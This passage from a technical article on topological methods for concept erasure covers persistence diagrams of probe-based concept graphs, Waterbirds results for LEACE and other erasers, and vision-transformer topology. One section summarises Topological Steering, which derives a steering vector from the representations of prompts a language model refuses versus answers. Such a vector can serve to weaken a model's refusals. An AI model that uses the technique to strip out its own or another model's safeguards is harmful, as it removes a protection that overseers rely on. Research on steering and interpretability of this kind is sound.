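3. Draw a graph with a vertex at height mᵢ for each concept and, between each pair, a connecting vertex at height ρ·min(mᵢ, mⱼ).
4. Lower a threshold from the top of the graph. Each concept starts its own component, and components merge when the threshold reaches a vertex that connects them. The component with the lower starting height dies, and the diagram records the height of the merger and the height at which the component started.

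Suppose background has a score of 0.6, bird type 0.5 and brightness 0.3. The vertex connecting bird type and background has a score of 0.4, the one connecting background and brightness 0.15, and the one connecting bird type and brightness 0.03. Bird type then merges with background at 0.4, and brightness joins them at 0.15. The connection between bird type and brightness doesn't affect the diagram, and wouldn't at any score up to 0.15.

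To edit the representations, a researcher changes the diagram and trains a transformation to match it. Separating bird type from background means lowering their merger from 0.4 to 0 while preserving the scores. If training cut only the direct connection, bird type would still be connected to background through brightness, at 0.03. The method therefore refits the probes and rebuilds the graph at every step. It also stops gradients from flowing through min(mᵢ, mⱼ), because training could otherwise weaken a connection by making one of the concepts unreadable.

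Interference can come from correlations in the data as well as from the way a model encodes two concepts. In the earlier example of two features on separate axes that agree in 90% of images, erasing one with LEACE reduces the variance a linear probe can explain in the other from 100% to 36%. The interference is 0.64, all of it due to the correlation.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Pont and Garth tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The task is to recognise the type of bird, and the concept to erase is the background. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

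The representations came from the layer just before the classifier in a ResNet-50 and were reduced from 2,048 dimensions to 128. To disentangle bird type from background, Pont and Garth trained a two-layer MLP to lower the interference between them, then applied an existing eraser to its output.

Leakage here is twice the balanced accuracy minus 100%, where balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracies on land and on water. Chance is therefore 0%, and a perfect probe scores 100%. All the edits in the table reduced leakage to a linear probe from 80.22% to below 10%. *Leakage within bird type* uses separate linear probes for landbirds and waterbirds, and *non-linear leakage* uses an MLP probe.

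| Edit | Worst-group accuracy | Leakage within bird type | Non-linear leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.54% | 85.71% | 79.83% |
| LEACE | 13.71% | 72.35% | 74.60% |
| Disentangling, then LEACE | 74.45% | 60.76% | 78.63% |
| Obliviator | 18.68% | 63.26% | 68.36% |
| Disentangling, then Obliviator | 69.30% | 59.62% | 75.02% |
| Direct erasure with TCR | 71.17% | 51.93% | 65.75% |

Disentangling before LEACE raised worst-group accuracy by 61 points, well above its level before any editing. But an MLP could still identify the background almost as well as in the original representations, with a leakage of 78.63%, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 89%. This was slightly more than an MLP could recover after LEACE alone, so the benefit of disentangling is that it preserves the task while the background is hidden from linear probes.

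The 90% example suggests why these results occur together. If a is the bird type and b the erased background, LEACE leaves a − 0.8b, which is ±0.2 when the two match and ±1.8 when they don't. The sign still gives the bird type, but moderate noise can reverse it in the matching images. Any linear score that is uncorrelated with b and treats the two bird types symmetrically must have an average size nine times as large for mismatched images as for matching ones.

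A network trained before the erasure can reduce the noise, which makes the bird type easier to read. Less noise also separates ±0.2 from ±1.8 more clearly, which makes the background easier for an MLP to recover. A less noisy encoding should therefore increase both worst-group accuracy and non-linear leakage, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

It is also unclear how much topology contributed. The disentangling experiments used only two concepts, so the graph had two scores and one connection, and the diagram contained the same three numbers. A loss that lowered the connection and held the scores fixed would express the same goal without computing persistence. Direct erasure didn't use the connection. The comparison with LEACE was between a trained non-linear network followed by an eraser and the eraser alone, without a control that trained the same network on the three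 numbers directly.

Across seven erasers, disentangling raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 54 points on Waterbirds and 21 points on a set of short biographies, but only about 6 points on two other text datasets. Disentangling also increased the time for LEACE on Waterbirds from 0.03 to 47 seconds. The number of concept pairs to test for interference grows with the square of the number of concepts.

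Persistence plays a larger role in a second experiment by Pont and Garth, which used up to 20 concepts. They trained small image classifiers to match the concept diagram of a larger one, using the overlap between the probes' directions instead of interference. For one small network, accuracy on 100 classes was 73.7%, against 73.4% for the best other method, and linear probes explained 60.1% of the variance in the larger network's concepts, against 54.5%. For another, an existing method did better on both measures. None of the other methods trained the small network to match the same scores and overlaps without persistence, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topology either.

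### Concepts that the graph misses

The topology in a TCR describes how concepts merge in a graph built from linear probes and a linear eraser, not the shape of the set on which the representations lie.

For the interaction z = (a, b) with c = ab, the score of c is zero, so the graph treats c as absent. In the umbrella and door example, a linear probe can read openness but not the class, because both classes have the same mean. The class has a score of zero, and computing its interference with openness would require dividing by zero. The graph therefore can't represent this entanglement or provide a training signal to undo it.

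The method does no better with a circle of hues, because the diagram tracks only how components merge and would miss a loop even in the concept graph. The MLP used for editing is flexible enough to straighten some curves, but matching the target diagram doesn't require it to.

The dependence on linear probes has one advantage. Pont and Garth prove that one version of the diagram, based on squared error and the overlap between probes, stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates. Stretching an axis, which shortened the life of the square's loop, does not affect this version. They acknowledge that their graph includes only pairwise relations and that non-linear information may remain after an edit. Their framework allows non-linear concept scores, but they did not test whether such scores would help with curved features.

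### Topological Steering and losses for training

Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, compute persistence on the representations themselves, but in language models. They collect representations for prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, reduce them to 32 dimensions and compute a persistence diagram for each group. They look for long-lived components in the refused group that have no close match in the answered group. For each one, they subtract the average of nearby representations in the answered group from the component's average. The steering vector is a weighted sum of these differences.

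The final edit adds this vector to every representation, so it is ordinary linear steering. By default, the method uses only components, the clusters formed by repeatedly joining the nearest groups. It can find a better direction when a behaviour has several separate clusters, but it can't follow a curve between them.

The researchers measured how well a direction separates the groups by dividing the gap between their averages by the standard deviation of all the projections. In five of six models, the topological direction improved this score by only 0.001–0.018 over the ordinary difference of means. But the ordinary direction already scored 1.95–1.98 in those models, and the score can't exceed 2 if the groups are equally large. In the sixth model, the score rose from 0.50 to 1.25. Guérand and Nguyen say that the results depend on preprocessing and tuning, and that the method isn't intended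 to beat highly optimized geometric methods.

Topological losses can also shape a model during training. In one standard use that Carrière and colleagues describe, the loss pushes a network's latent space towards the same persistence diagram as the input data, so that compression preserves components and loops. In another, a convolutional network learns to find distinctive points in images by producing a map with long-lived peaks at those points.

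To train a disentangled image model, one could require that changing one latent coordinate across a batch of images leaves the topology of the batch intact. Matching the persistence diagram of the latent space to that of the data wouldn't be enough, because the diagram depends only on distances. Rotating the latent space preserves all distances while mixing its axes, so the loss couldn't determine which axis should hold which feature. Either way, training produces a new model with more convenient features and doesn't show how to edit a pretrained backbone's features.

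### Topology in pretrained vision transformers

A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no topological intervention on non-linearly encoded geometry in a pretrained vision transformer. Zhou and colleagues' proposal to intervene this way on depth features therefore seems untested. The disentangling method edits a vision model's features but describes only linearly readable concepts, and Topological Steering works on language models.

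Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-IV*, applied persistent homology to a vision transformer, but only to observe it. They trained a small model on 100 ImageNet classes and tracked the persistence diagram of one image's 197 tokens from layer to layer. During training, the diagrams of neighbouring layers became more alike, though larger changes remained around layers 3, 10 and 12. They measured distances in the original space, so a layer that only lengthened all the token vectors would also have changed the diagram.

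They warn that 197 points in 384 dimensions are too few to reveal the true shape of the representations. The tokens of one image also differ in many ways at once, so a loop among them may not correspond to a single feature. Images that vary in a single known way, such as an object turning through a full circle, would give a clearer test.

Even a reliable diagram of such a loop wouldn't be enough to specify an edit. Suppose we trained a map to erase hue from a circle of representations by removing the loop. The map could cut the circle and open it into a half circle, which has no loop. This would meet the training objective, but every hue would still have its own position, so an MLP could decode the hue. The diagram isn't enough to specify a steering edit either, because rotating the circle by 120 degrees turns red into green and green into blue but leaves the diagram unchanged.
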